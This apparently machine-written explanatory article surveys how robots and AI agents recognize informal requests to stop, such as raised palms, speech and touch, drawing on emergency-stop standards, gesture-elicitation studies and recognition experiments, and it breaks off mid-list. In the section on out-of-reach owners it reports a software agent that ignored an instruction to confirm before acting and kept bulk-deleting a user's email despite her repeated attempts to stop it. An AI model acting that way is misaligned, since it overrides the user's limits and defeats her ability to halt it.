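# How Robots and AI Agents Recognize Informal and Nonverbal Requests to Stop

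## What an informal stop signal is and why a button does not replace it

An informal stop signal is any gesture, word, sound, touch or reaction by which a person asks a machine to stop without using its designated stop control. Suppose a woman on a narrow pavement sees a delivery robot rolling towards her and raises her palm. She has never used the robot, and she does not know who runs it or where its stop button is, if it has one. Most human drivers would brake for her. Whether the robot stops depends on its cameras, its software and what its designers expected pedestrians to do.

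The person who gives such a signal, the signaller, may be a user, a bystander or an official such as a police officer. Some signallers raise a palm, cross their arms overhead or pat the air downwards. Others speak, and their tone can matter as much as their words, since "okay, okay" may mean "go on" or "enough". Someone close to a robot arm may push it away or hold on to it. People also flinch, gasp or step back without deciding to.

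Flinching does not quite fit the definition, because someone who flinches is not asking for anything, whereas a raised palm is normally a deliberate request. An observer may infer from a flinch that the person would like the machine to stop, but the inference can be wrong. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which professional dancers improvised with robot arms while other team members held the stop buttons. During one dance, an arm bumped a dancer's back. The button operator grimaced and tensed her shoulders but did not press the button, because she thought the dancer was taking the risk on purpose. The dancer later spoke of the improvisation with pleasure.

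At the same workshop, somebody replayed a movement on the wrong robot arm, which then moved towards a dancer who was leaning back on cushions. The dancer drew both arms in and glanced at the button operator. The man at the control software made a concerned noise and stood up. Nobody spoke, and the operator pressed the button after about ten seconds. A machine that took account of the people around it might have stopped several seconds earlier, although one that halted at every grimace would have ruined the first dance. The team chose these clips to illustrate its themes, so they don't show how often either situation occurs.

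### The emergency stop and the protective stop

Machines with moving parts commonly have two kinds of stop. An emergency stop is a dedicated control, usually a red button, that a person uses to halt a machine in danger. ISO (2006), the international standards body, defined its function as averting or reducing hazards and specified that a single human action must trigger it. A protective stop is triggered by the machine's own safety system, for instance when a person comes too close. Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, reserves the red button for emergencies and uses what it calls a safeguard stop for routine interruptions. Laser scanners or light curtains (rows of beams that a person breaks by walking through) typically trigger the safeguard stop. Emergency and protective stops can also differ in stop category, which is roughly whether the motors keep their power. Microsoft's *5.1 Robot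 Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have both, with the emergency stop independent of the protective stop.

Even a good protective stop does not replace hand signals, because it does not respond to what a person wants. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports on a humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees, without being asked, when a person comes round the corner. This kind of trigger depends on where the person is, so it stops the robot when a colleague walks up to hand over a box but not when someone outside its range waves both arms. The robot arms in the dance workshops also had an automatic halt, which locked them when joint position, speed, acceleration or torque exceeded the manufacturer's limits. The dancers often encountered this halt, which cut short improvisations they wanted to continue, and they never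 found a satisfactory way to anticipate it.

The button responds very reliably to what a person wants, partly because it has only one meaning. The American electrical standard for industrial machinery, as quoted by *In Compliance Magazine*, reserves red on yellow for emergency stops only. According to the switch maker IDEC, the current international standard even advises against putting text or symbols on the device.

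An emergency stop button also has a known location. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires emergency stop controls to be identifiable, visible and quickly accessible, and to work at all times and in every operating mode. It exempts some machinery, such as hand-held tools and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

Engineers can calculate and certify the failure rate of the circuit behind a stop button. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* puts the probability of a dangerous failure at 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the emergency stop on its robot arm, or one in about 35 million hours. The figure for the protective stop is 1.78 × 10⁻⁷, or one in about 5.6 million hours. These figures cover the equipment but not the person using it. The operator in the dance workshop, who had sat with her hand poised over the button, said afterwards that she had feared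 she had not "pressed it properly".

Industrial safety engineers have also found a way to use people's reactions. A worker who programs a robot up close often holds an enabling device, a switch that lets the robot move only while the worker keeps it pressed. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, notes that the American robot standard requires a three-position version, which stops the robot if the worker either lets go or squeezes harder. A startled person is likely to do one or the other, so the reaction itself stops the robot, without a camera or a guess about what the person meant. This works only if the worker's hand is already on the switch.

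### Who cannot press the button

Most people who encounter a robot in a public place do not control a switch that can stop it. *Walking with Robots*, a 2026 video study of robots in transit spaces, calls people who encounter a robot without using it "incidentally co-present persons". It also recounts earlier studies of food delivery robots in Europe, the United States and South Korea. In Tallinn, passers-by helped robots that were stuck in the snow, although these robots are portrayed as fully autonomous and needing no support from the people around them. No company can brief everyone who might walk down a street, but a factory can prepare for bystanders. OSHA's guidance has employers include passers-by in their risk assessments and check that awareness training reaches staff such as cleaners, who may cross the guarded perimeter.

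A stop button doesn't help an owner who is too far away to press it. In February 2026 Yue, an AI director at Meta, set OpenClaw, an open-source software agent, to work on her email. According to Willison (2026), who reproduces her post and describes the chat, she had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages in bulk. She typed "What's going on?" from her phone and tried repeatedly to stop it, but failed, and finally ran to the computer on which the agent was running. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* attributes the incident to a lack of safeguards that would have kept a human in the loop. Taken literally, her opening question asks for information, but a human assistant who got it halfway through emptying an inbox would probably have paused.

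The problem of full hands is easier and can be partly solved with a different emergency stop device, which need not be a button. ANSI, the American standards institute, also permits wires, ropes, bars, handles and foot pedals. These suit an operator who stands in a predictable place, but they would have helped less at a hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, in March 2026. An employee there had accidentally started a humanoid robot's high-energy dance, according to ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026). VnExpress' *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* describes one worker who grabbed the robot from behind while trying to open its control app. Two more joined in, and all three had to keep ducking its arms. The damage was limited to some spilled sauce, but the robot kept dancing while three people had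 their hands on or near it, which is about as plain a request to stop as touch allows.

The dancers had a similar difficulty, since the one steering a robot arm held its guiding buttons and often used both hands. Their team assigned a separate person to each arm's stop button. That works, but it requires an extra person per robot, who has to guess when someone else wants to stop.

A person with paralysis may be unable to reach any button. Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, put a wheeled robot with an arm in the home of a 39-year-old man for twelve days. He had clinically complete quadriplegia from a spinal cord injury 19 years earlier. He wore a fabric sleeve on each forearm, each with 128 electrodes that detected the faint muscle activity that remained when he tried to move his wrists. Software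 classified these signals as gestures and turned them into robot movements. He used the robot to drink from a cup, wipe his face and scratch his shoulder, so the arm often worked right against his body. He could not press the run-stop button on the robot's head, though a researcher or caregiver could.

He had other ways to halt the robot. If he relaxed, the software registered "rest" and sent no movement command. He could leave gesture mode with a voice command, and when the robot drove itself between rooms, it advanced only while he kept signalling. But all of these depended on a gesture classifier or a speech recognizer. The classifier correctly identified 90.9% of gestures on his left arm, and 98.0% on his right after the team cut that arm's set from five gestures to three. Averaging successive readings reduced false positives from 4.2% to 0.1% on the left and from 8.3% to 0.5% on the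 right. The sleeves slipped, and the team retrained the software a median of twice a day. After a night without sleep, he seemed to miss several cues during data collection.

This performance is good for fetching a cup but would be poor as the only way to stop a machine, even allowing for the difference between these percentages, which count classifications, and Doosan's figures, which count hours. The team had other safeguards. A researcher stayed nearby, and the motors cut out when a joint met too much resistance. A steering error did make the arm touch the man's torso, but it did not hurt him. The study had only one user, at home, so it cannot show how common any of this would be, but it is a clear case of a machine whose main user depends on somebody else to press its stop button.

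### Missed stops and needless stops

A machine that tries to recognize informal signals can carry on when a person wanted it to stop (a missed stop, or false negative) or stop when nobody wanted it to (a needless stop, or false positive).

| | The machine stops | The machine carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wants it to stop** | Correct stop | **Missed stop**: the agent goes on deleting Yue's email |
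| **Nobody wants it to stop** | **Needless stop**: the robot arm locks in the middle of a dance | Correct continuation |

The rows concern what people want, which is not quite the same as what is dangerous. A missed stop may do no harm, and a stop nobody wanted may be sensible engineering, as the arm's limits presumably were.

The table also includes missed stops that a failure rate like Doosan's does not count, in which the circuit works but the person who wants a stop cannot reach the button. Recognizing informal signals can reduce these missed stops, but it also causes some needless ones, because any detector sensitive enough to catch a half-raised hand will sometimes react to a hand brushing away a fly. How many needless stops are worth accepting depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

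### From the signal to the restart

For the delivery robot to do right by the woman on the pavement, it has to get through six steps:

1. **Detect the signal.** The robot's software has to pick a raised palm out of a moving image, perhaps in poor light.
2. **Decide whom it is for.** She may be hailing a bus behind the robot.
3. **Weigh the evidence.** Hers is an ambiguous signal, one that could be a request to stop but could also mean something else or be meant for someone else. The robot needs some rule for how sure is sure enough.
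4. **Stop.** It should do so without spilling its load or blocking the kerb.
5. **Hold.** Her arm will come down after a second or two, and that alone does not mean "go".
6. **Resume.** Something has to count as permission to move, and it matters who gives it.

When someone presses a stop button, it is clear that they have given a signal, which machine it is for and what it means, so a simple circuit can handle it. The EU regulation also specifies how the machine holds the stop and resumes. The stop command stays in force until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it allows a restart but does not trigger one. For a raised palm, designers have to work out all of these steps themselves, and the system can only estimate whether the gesture occurred, whom it was for and what it meant.

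That is a strong reason to add recognition of informal signals while keeping the button. The EU treats even the emergency stop only as a backup to other safeguards, and there is much less reason to rely on a camera-based recognizer alone. It can fail in glare or darkness, or when the signaller is behind the robot. It is sensible to let the recognizer cause a stop but not prevent or cancel one, so that the button and the protective stop still work normally when it misses a signal.

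## Which gestures people use to stop a machine

Someone has to decide which gestures a robot should look for, such as a raised palm. Developers of gesture-controlled robots long made this choice themselves, but many researchers now ask the public through gesture elicitation studies. In these studies, the researcher presents a command, such as "stop" or "turn left", and each participant invents a gesture for it.

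Elicitation studies began with symbols rather than gestures. *Formalizing Agreement Analysis for Elicitation Studies* (Vatavu and Wobbrock, 2015) gives the example of a designer who needs a toolbar icon for an unfamiliar spreadsheet command. The designer asks 20 people to draw one, groups equivalent drawings, and checks how much people agree. Literature reviews cited in *An Approach to Elicit Human-Understandable Robot Expressions to Support Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) found more than 267 gesture elicitation studies, which on average collected 723 gestures from 25 participants for 16 commands.

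### How to measure agreement

The agreement rate is the share of pairs of participants who propose the same gesture for the same command. If *n* people each propose one gesture, and *nᵢ* of them propose gesture *i*, the rate is

AR = Σ *nᵢ*(*nᵢ* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Suppose ten people each invent a gesture for "stop". Six raise a palm, three cross their arms and one waves. The six form 15 pairs that agree, and the three form another 3. Ten people make 45 pairs, so the agreement rate, which is the share of pairs that agree, is 18/45, or 0.40. It would be 0 if everyone chose a different gesture and 1 if everyone chose the same one.

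Earlier studies instead added up the squares of each gesture's share, which gives 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 in the example. The older score is higher because it in effect counts each person as agreeing with themselves, and the difference shrinks as the number of participants grows.

Vatavu and Wobbrock also propose bands for agreement rates: low up to 0.1, medium up to 0.3, high up to 0.5 and very high above that. The example's rate of 0.40 is therefore high, but a robot that recognized only the raised palm would still miss the stop requests of four people in ten. For a safety function, it is more useful to know how many people a gesture covers. In the example, the palm covers 60% of people, and adding crossed arms raises that to 90%.

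Both figures depend on which gestures the researcher counts as the same. If four of the six had raised one palm and two had raised both, counting these as different gestures would leave only 10 of the 45 pairs in agreement and lower the rate to 0.22. *Eliciting Gestures for Novel Note-taking Interactions* (2021) reports that its own scores depended on such decisions. *Gesture Agreement Assessment Using Description Vectors* (2019) proposes a measure that gives partial credit to gestures with features in common. In a study with neurosurgeons, this measure produced agreement scores 2.64 times as high as those from existing measures. *Iterative Design of Gestures During Elicitation* (2021) reports another criticism, that agreement scores ignore how often people would agree by chance.

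### The raised palm

*User-Defined Body Gestures for Navigational Control of a Humanoid Robot* (Obaid, Häring and colleagues, 2012) reports an elicitation study with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The 35 participants, all from Germany, each invented one gesture for each of eleven movement commands, for a total of 385. Participants watched a video of Nao performing an action, then gestured to the real robot from about two metres away. An instructor then triggered the action remotely so that the gesture appeared to work. For "stop", Nao was already moving when the participant gestured.

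The team's example of a stop gesture is an open palm facing the robot. This gesture does not indicate a direction, so it avoids a problem with pointing. When someone facing Nao points to their right, Nao has to work out whether they mean their right or its own, and participants differed on this.

Average agreement across the eleven commands was 0.23 by the older formula, or about 0.18 by the newer one. This average is a poor guide to agreement on "stop" because it includes the commands for moving and turning left and right. Average agreement was the same for the 17 participants who had some experience with robots or gesture tracking and the 18 who had none, but the inexperienced participants more often used their whole body or acted out what they wanted, for instance by sitting down to make the robot sit. Most bystanders would presumably be inexperienced too.

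Participants took an average of 2.25 seconds to begin a gesture after the video. A machine moving at walking pace covers about three metres in that time, although a person in its path might react faster because they would not have to think of a gesture for an experiment. Participants also tended to talk to Nao, though they knew it did not respond to speech, and 22 of the 35 said they would prefer to combine speech with gestures. Several experienced participants would have preferred to stop Nao by voice.

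*Drone & Me* (Cauchard and colleagues, 2015) found much stronger agreement on how to stop a drone. In the study, 19 people in the United States interacted outdoors with a quadcopter that seemed to obey them while an experimenter secretly steered it, a method called Wizard of Oz. Each of 18 cards described only how the drone should start and end, and participants could use gestures, sounds or anything else. To stop the drone in flight, everyone held out a palm, so agreement among the gestures was 1.00, the maximum. Agreement among the spoken commands was 0.80.

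These participants agreed less on the gestures for some other commands. Agreement scores were 0.28 for landing, 0.32 for taking off and 0.51 for "stop following", even though the last is also a kind of stop. Perhaps people show a palm when they want the drone to stop moving, whereas someone who wants it to stop following them may be happy for it to fly elsewhere.

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2021) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *A Proposed Set of Communicative Gestures for Human Robot Interaction*. They recruited 190 people, mostly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 135 finished. Each participant stood or sat alone in front of a camera, without a robot, and invented gestures for 25 commands, including telling a robot "to stop in place". In a second stage, participants copied gestures from demonstration videos.

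Tan and colleagues saw large variation in the invented gestures. Instead of calculating agreement rates, they trained the same recognition software on each set of gestures. Accuracy was 17–21% for the invented gestures and about 80% for the copied ones. They concluded that people do not share a common set of gestures for robots and that researchers should standardize one.

That may be right for the 25 commands as a whole, but it is weak evidence about "stop". The list includes commands such as "I will follow you" and "watch me", for which few people have a familiar gesture. It also includes both "stop" and "pause". If every participant had raised a palm for both, people would have agreed perfectly, but the software would still have confused the two commands. Some of the variation may also be cultural, because the participants came from six continents, whereas the drone study recruited from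 one American university and nearby companies. A standard set of gestures would also be of little help to a pedestrian who has never learned it.

### Stopping a self-driving car

The largest of these studies to deal with pedestrians is an online survey of 124 people, reported in *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions Between Pedestrians and AVs* (Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues, 2026). The survey asked them to imagine negotiating a road crossing with a driverless car. Participants watched short looping videos of nine gestures and rated how applicable each was, from 1 to 7, rather than inventing gestures themselves.

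A single raised palm had the highest average, 5.87. Two open palms facing the car, which the researchers intended as an emergency stop, averaged 5.54, and a forward motion for "go ahead" averaged 5.40. An arm movement meant to send the car around an obstacle had the lowest average, 3.62.

Participants also ranked the nine gestures. The raised palm was the first choice of 42.7% and among the top three for 80.6%. Some of the other gestures also meant "stop", but others meant "go ahead" or "slow down", so 42.7% is not the share of people who would use a palm to stop a car.

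A separate task gives a better idea of what people would use. Participants chose, from nine videos, the gesture that best accompanied each of three voice commands. For "Car, stop", 86.3% (107 people) chose the raised palm and ten more chose two palms, for a combined 94%. If these choices had been proposals in an elicitation study, the agreement rate would be about 0.75, or 0.89 if one palm and two palms counted as the same gesture. However, choosing from videos is easier than inventing a gesture, and anyone who would have done something else could not show it.

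The expected gesture was also the choice of 88.7% for "Car, go ahead" and 79.8% for "Car, slow down". Clérigo and colleagues identify two sources of ambiguity in the remaining answers:

- **Overlapping meanings.** Of the 25 people who did not choose the expected gesture for "slow down", ten chose the one for "go back" and eight chose one or two raised palms. A car that stopped for these eight would be doing more than they had asked, but it would at least be slowing down.
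- **Uncertainty about the target.** Four people paired a raised palm with "Car, go ahead", which looks like a contradiction. One participant's comment suggests an explanation: the palm could be holding the car back while another pedestrian goes ahead.

Some of these answers may be mistakes. The survey reused its numbered labels but changed the order of the videos, so anyone who remembered a gesture by its number could have picked the wrong one.

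The researchers recommend using gestures to confirm speech rather than as separate commands. If the words and the gesture conflict, they want the system to enter a fail-safe state or take no action. For a request to stop, these two responses can have opposite effects, because a moving car that takes no action keeps driving. Someone who shouts "stop" while making a conflicting gesture would probably prefer the fail-safe state.

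### Where conventions clash

Study participants tend to borrow gestures from interfaces they already know, which researchers call "legacy bias." Shared cultural metaphors may produce higher agreement, as Kostic, Dumas and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploring Mid-Air Hand Interaction in Data Visualization*. Traffic is an obvious model for stop gestures, and Clérigo and colleagues attribute the high ratings of the palm gestures to their resemblance to familiar road signals. Borrowing spares people from learning a new gesture, but it causes problems where people have learned different ones.

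Jane L. E, Ilene L. E and colleagues (2017), in *Drone & Wo*, repeated the American drone study with 16 young people from universities in Shanghai. They used the same model of drone and translated the cards into Chinese. Participants split between the palm and a T shape, a common East Asian gesture for "stop", so agreement on this task was low. Average agreement across all the tasks was nearly the same in the two countries (0.51 in China and 0.53 in the United States).

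Based on the American study alone, a designer could reasonably have built a drone that recognized only the palm as a signal to stop. That drone would not have stopped for some of the Shanghai participants, and E and colleagues point out that the stop command has to be intuitive for safe flying.

Speech could have made up for part of this. The Chinese participants combined sound and gesture in 45% of interactions, compared with 26% for the Americans. Usually the two meant the same thing, as when someone held out a palm and said "stop". But one participant pointed upwards to show that the command concerned them, and only the word "stop" made this a request to stop nearby. With 16 participants in one country and 19 in the other, the studies are too small to estimate how common each gesture is, but they do show that a design that recognizes only the palm gesture is risky.

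Conventions also differ between occupations. *FR-GESTURE* (Foteinos, Angelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents twelve gestures for firefighters and other first responders to command a ground robot. Some are new, and others come from hand signals that firefighters and task forces already use. Experienced responders commented on the list, and the team revised it several times. The gesture for "freeze" is a fist held at head level with either hand, and the set does not include a single raised palm.

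That leaves a civilian and a first responder with different signals for the same request. A worse problem is that some gestures a civilian might use to stop the robot have another meaning in this set:

| Gesture | What a civilian might mean | What it means in the first responders' set |
|---|---|---|
| One raised palm | Stop | Nothing |
| Both hands raised | Stop at once | "I need help": the robot informs the command centre |
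| Hands crossed at head or chest level | Stop | "Emergency situation", for instance a trapped colleague |
| Hands raised, palms crossed above the head | Stop | "Operation finished": the robot returns to its ground station |
| Fist at head level | Unclear | "Freeze": the robot stops moving |

If a resident in a damaged building raises both hands to keep this robot away, a robot that follows the list will inform the command centre that a first responder needs support. That command does not include stopping. The gesture set is reasonable for the trained people it was designed for, but untrained people will also be present at a disaster.

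Letting several gestures mean "stop" would easily solve part of the problem. Obaid and colleagues selected the most popular gesture for each command, and elicitation studies commonly aim for a set in which no two commands share a gesture. This is sensible for an interface with many commands, but a drone could accept the palm, the T shape and the fist for "stop", as long as none of them already has another meaning. Raised hands are harder because they have another meaning for the rescue robot. It could respond to both meanings by halting and informing the command centre.

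### What frightened people do

Nearly everyone in these studies had reason to be calm. In the American drone study, 16 of the 19 participants reported feeling safe, and some worried more about the drone than about themselves. Seven let it come within 1.5 feet (about 45 centimetres). Several still said they would like an emergency landing interface, although the drone had responded to their gestures throughout. The survey on self-driving cars involved no danger, time pressure, road noise or moving vehicle. About three quarters of its participants were 20 to 24 years old, and most were Portuguese.

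People also may not gesture at all. Elicitation studies ask participants for a gesture, so they do not measure how often people would make one unprompted. *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (2025) cites research that found pedestrians gesture infrequently in real traffic. People gestured much more often in *I See Your Gesture*, a virtual-reality experiment by Epke, Kooijman and de Winter (2021) in which they met an automated vehicle. Participants knew they were in an experiment, and they chose to use their hands in 70% of trials, which left the vehicle with no hand signal to detect in the other 30%.

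Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how urgency affects gestures in *Enhancing Gesture-Based Human-Drone Interaction in Emergency Scenarios*. Their 12 participants wore headsets that showed the view from a drone, while the researchers used a flexible round board to simulate obstacles. In the most urgent situations, participants gestured faster and more smoothly than when there was no emergency. The smoothness is more surprising than the speed, since panic might be expected to make movements jerkier. It may matter that the obstacle threatened a distant drone rather than the participant's own body. A person about to be hit might throw up both arms, turn away or freeze.

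None of these experiments put people in front of a physical robot that was out of control. *I See Your Gesture* comes closest, in that its results point to confusion when the automated vehicle does not yield. In the Nao and drone studies, a hidden or half-hidden person made sure the machine cooperated. Those studies therefore record what people try first, and someone whose raised palm has no effect is likely to try something else.

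The incidents in the previous section give some idea of what people might do when a machine ignores their first signal. Yue ran to her computer, and the restaurant workers in Cupertino took hold of the robot. These are only two cases, and neither was an experiment, but a recognizer that can identify only the gestures of calm volunteers would have been of little use in either. Researchers could study such second attempts safely by having a small robot or a simulated car ignore the first signal and recording what people do next.

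## How a machine detects a stop gesture

Some gesture recognizers classify a camera image directly. Others first reduce the image to a few dozen points on a person's body or hand, called keypoints, and classify their arrangement. The keypoints leave out clothing, skin colour and background, which are irrelevant to whether someone wants the machine to stop.

### From an image to a command

Rollo (2026), in *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding*, describes a recognizer of this kind in FollowMe, a system that dates from 2023. A wheeled robot follows one person around a laboratory, and that person can pause it by showing an open hand. The software works in five steps:

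1. Find the person. One neural network outlines everyone in the image and removes the background. Another compares each person with stored pictures of the robot's user and picks out the user.
2. Find the hand. MediaPipe, a hand-tracking program, marks 21 keypoints on it.
3. Normalize the keypoints. The program gives each position relative to the centre of the palm and corrects for the size of the hand, so it no longer matters where in the image the hand is or how large it appears.
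4. Classify the pose. Each keypoint has three coordinates, which makes 63 numbers. A support vector machine, a program that learns boundaries between groups of examples, sorts them into an open hand ("wait"), a closed hand ("follow") or anything else, which the robot ignores.
5. Smooth the results. The robot acts only after five identical results in a row.

Rollo trained the classifier on 400 images of hands and tested it on 12,000 images from eight people. The classifier recognized 99% of the open hands, and 98% of the images it labelled "wait" showed an open hand. These results apply only to the fourth step.

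A pedestrian's hand may be too far away for 21 keypoints. Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026), in *Gesture Matters*, instead used 17 keypoints on the whole body, from the nose to the ankles, to classify pedestrians' gestures towards cars. They normalized these by the size of the torso, which they calculated as the average of four distances between the shoulders (LS, RS) and the hips (LH, RH):

*s* = (|LS − LH| + |LS − RH| + |RS − LH| + |RS − RH|) / 4

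The software then subtracts the midpoint of the hips, *c*, from each keypoint *p* and divides by the torso size, *s*, to get (*p* − *c*)/*s*. If a woman's torso measures 200 pixels and her raised hand is 300 pixels above her hips, the hand's normalized height is 1.5. If she stands twice as far from the camera, both lengths halve and the result is still 1.5. Mahdi and colleagues chose the torso because its size hardly changes when someone gestures, whereas raising an arm changes a person's total height in the image.

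These body keypoints end at the wrists, so software that relies on them cannot tell a palm from a fist. In *HRI-Gestures*, Kollakidou, Haarslev and colleagues (2022) trained a network to distinguish "agree" from "disagree". On people it had not encountered before, it was right 49.6% of the time, about chance, because many participants had put a thumb up or down. For stopping, this limitation could be harmless or even useful, since some people raise a palm and others a fist. It would be a serious problem in FollowMe, where a closed hand means "follow", so a firefighter who raised a fist to stop the robot would set it moving.

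### Held poses and movements

*A Framework for User-Defined Body Gestures to Control a Humanoid Robot* (Obaid, Kistler and colleagues) distinguishes static gestures, which a person moves into and then holds, such as a raised palm, from dynamic gestures, in which the movement carries the meaning, such as a wave. Software can quickly classify a static gesture from a single image, but Foteinos and colleagues point out that single-image methods cannot capture movement.

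To recognize a stop gesture, a machine needs information about both position and motion, because a raised hand may be the start of a wave. Mahdi and colleagues tested this on 180 outdoor video clips of people asking a car to stop, waving it on, thanking or greeting the driver, or not gesturing. Using only positions, their classifier recognized 59% of the stop gestures and tended to confuse them with thanks and greetings. When they added the speed and acceleration of the hands, this rose to 71%, and overall accuracy rose from 83% to 87%. The percentages fit a test set of 54 clips with 17 stop gestures, so the improvement for stop gestures would be only two clips. Motion data plausibly helps, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

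Movement also takes time to observe. Obaid and colleagues' recognizer for "stop" required the hand to stay out in front for at least one second, and it had to detect that the hand was open for at least the last half second. A machine moving at walking pace travels well over a metre in that time.

### Why smoothing costs time

FollowMe's rule of five identical results causes a similar delay. The robot processes 7 to 10 images a second, depending on how many people are in view, so five images take 0.5 to 0.7 seconds. At its top speed of 0.3 metres per second, the robot moves about 15 to 20 centimetres in that time.

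Without the five-in-a-row rule, however, the robot would keep pausing for no reason. Judging by Rollo's test figures, the classifier mistook about 1% of the other hand poses for an open hand. At ten images a second, that is one false "wait" every ten seconds while a hand is in view. If the errors in successive images were independent, the chance of five in a row would be about one in ten billion.

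Unfortunately, a rule that makes false signals rarer makes true ones harder to register. The table assumes ten images a second and independent errors.

| Share of images classified correctly | Chance that the first five are all correct | Average time until five in a row are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 0.5 seconds |
| 90% | 59% | 0.7 seconds |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 seconds |
| 70% | 17% | 1.6 seconds |
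| 50% | 3% | 6.2 seconds |

With a very good classifier, smoothing delays the response by little more than the half-second minimum. With a mediocre one, many people will have lowered their hand before the robot responds, and it will miss their request to stop. A looser rule that accepts four matching images out of five helps. If the classifier labels 80% of images correctly, the chance that at least four of the first five are correct is 74%, compared with 33% for all five. A designer could also require fewer images for "wait" than for "follow", though FollowMe uses the same rule for both.

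Real errors are not independent. Misclassifications come in runs, because someone who holds a hand at an awkward angle will still be holding it that way a tenth of a second later. A long enough run can get a false signal past any smoothing rule or delay a real stop by much more than the table indicates.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar people

Obaid and colleagues built a recognizer for the gestures from the earlier Nao robot study, using a Kinect, a depth camera that tracks 20 body joints. For eight of the eleven gestures, they report a precision of 86–100% and an accuracy of 73–96%, with "stop" at the bottom of both ranges. The other three gestures did worse.

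The 22 participants each performed the stop gesture twice. Of these 44 attempts, the system classified 32 correctly, classified five wrongly, and did not respond to seven. Obaid and colleagues count only the seven as false negatives, which gives a recall (the share of real stop gestures recognized) of 82%. But in the other five, the system appears to have mistaken a stop gesture for a different command, so the robot would not have received the request to stop. If these are counted too, the system missed 12 of 44 stops, or 27%.

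The test conditions were favourable. Participants watched a video of the gesture, practised it and then performed it 1.5 metres from the sensor, with no robot present. The software recognised "stop" less reliably than most of the other gestures because it was the only one that required counting fingers, and the depth image was noisy around the hand.

Kollakidou and colleagues made a harder and more realistic test by telling people what to convey but not how. They recorded 17 people with four cameras, three of them near the ground, where many delivery and logistics robots have their cameras. The 20 classes include "stop", "get attention" and "be quiet", as well as passive behaviour such as walking away or talking on the phone. Their best network classified 84.9% of recordings correctly when it had trained on other recordings of the same people, but only 70.0% for three people who were not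 in its training data. A network trained only to detect whether someone was addressing the robot was right 95.9% of the time for new people.

The drop for new people can be far larger. Foteinos and colleagues collected 3,312 pairs of colour and depth images of seven people making first-responder gestures at distances of about one to seven metres. They tested four image classifiers in two ways. In the first test, they divided the images at random, so the same people appeared in both training and testing. In the second, they trained on five people, used a sixth to choose the best version of each classifier and tested on the seventh. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100.

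| Classifier | Images divided at random | Unseen person |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 96.4 | 87.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 92.5 | 65.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.1 | 52.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 90.9 | 39.7 |

The second column matters more than the first for a robot that meets strangers. A developer might reasonably pick any of the four based on the first column, but the second shows that ResNeXt-50 had largely learned what the particular people in its training images look like when they gesture. The second column is still weak evidence about strangers in general, because it comes from one person, who contributed 42 images of the "freeze" gesture.

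Radar avoids some of the problems cameras have. Song, Kianoush and colleagues (2025), in *Gesture-Based Robot Control Integrating Mm-wave Radar and Behavior Trees*, used a small radar sensor to control a robot arm with nine hand movements. They collected about 2,000 examples of each gesture in a laboratory, with only a hand above the sensor. Performance in training looked promising, but when they moved the system to a realistic setting, nearby people and electronic devices caused significant interference. After they added examples recorded there with five participants, the system reached an accuracy of 93.7% and a recall of 84.3% across all the gestures.

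The emergency stop in this system is a letter "S" drawn in the air. A stranger is unlikely to guess that, and even a trained operator has to draw most of the letter before the software can recognize it. In two of the other demonstrations, the same "S" was the command for the arm to put down a glass. Replacing the "S" with a raised palm would not be straightforward, because the radar software removes the background by filtering out whatever does not move. It would probably also filter out a palm that someone raises and then holds still.

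### Models that need no list of gestures

All of these recognizers have a fixed list of gestures, and a person who uses a different one gets no response or the wrong response. *How do Foundation Models Compare to Skeleton-Based Approaches for Gesture Recognition* (Käs, Burenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a list for warehouse robots in which crossed arms mean "no" or "stop". A hand held straight out means "give me". Two raised hands mean "follow me", so a visitor who raised both hands to keep such a robot away would be signaling it to follow.

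Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, might avoid this problem. They have learned from enormous collections of images and text, so a developer could ask one what the person in an image wants. Käs and colleagues compared this approach with two recognizers they had trained on recordings of their 13 participants, both of which exceeded 90% accuracy. Gemini Flash 2.0, a Google model that received only written descriptions of the gestures, chose the right gesture 42.1% of the time and included it in its top three choices 79.2% of the time.

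*Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) tested how well three models small enough to run on a single graphics card could classify traffic gestures in eight short videos of one actor. The models' F1 scores were between 0.14 and 0.39 out of 1, compared with 0.70 for captions written by licensed drivers. The human score was limited partly by the length of each segment, which was only eight frames, or about a quarter of a second.

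One of the models, Qwen2, answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 segments. A car that relied on it would hardly ever move when somebody was gesturing nearby, even if the person was waving it on. Yet Qwen2 would look like one of the safest recognizers if the only measure were missed stops.

A model can also recognize a gesture and still choose the wrong response. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) combined photographs of six hand gestures with eight written scenarios, such as a factory robot's working area or a hospital ward. The researchers asked five models to name the gesture and choose one of five responses, which ranged from halting immediately to taking no action. GPT-4o named the gesture correctly 98.4% of the time but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. Always giving the most common correct response for each scenario, without looking at the photograph, would have been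 right 58.3% of the time.

To find out where the difficulty lay, Kim and colleagues replaced the photograph with a written description of the gesture. No model then scored above 56.2%, so better eyesight would not have helped much. The models also failed in different directions:

- GPT-4o recognized the gesture but wrongly failed to intervene in 20.4% of cases, and it intervened needlessly in 2.9%.
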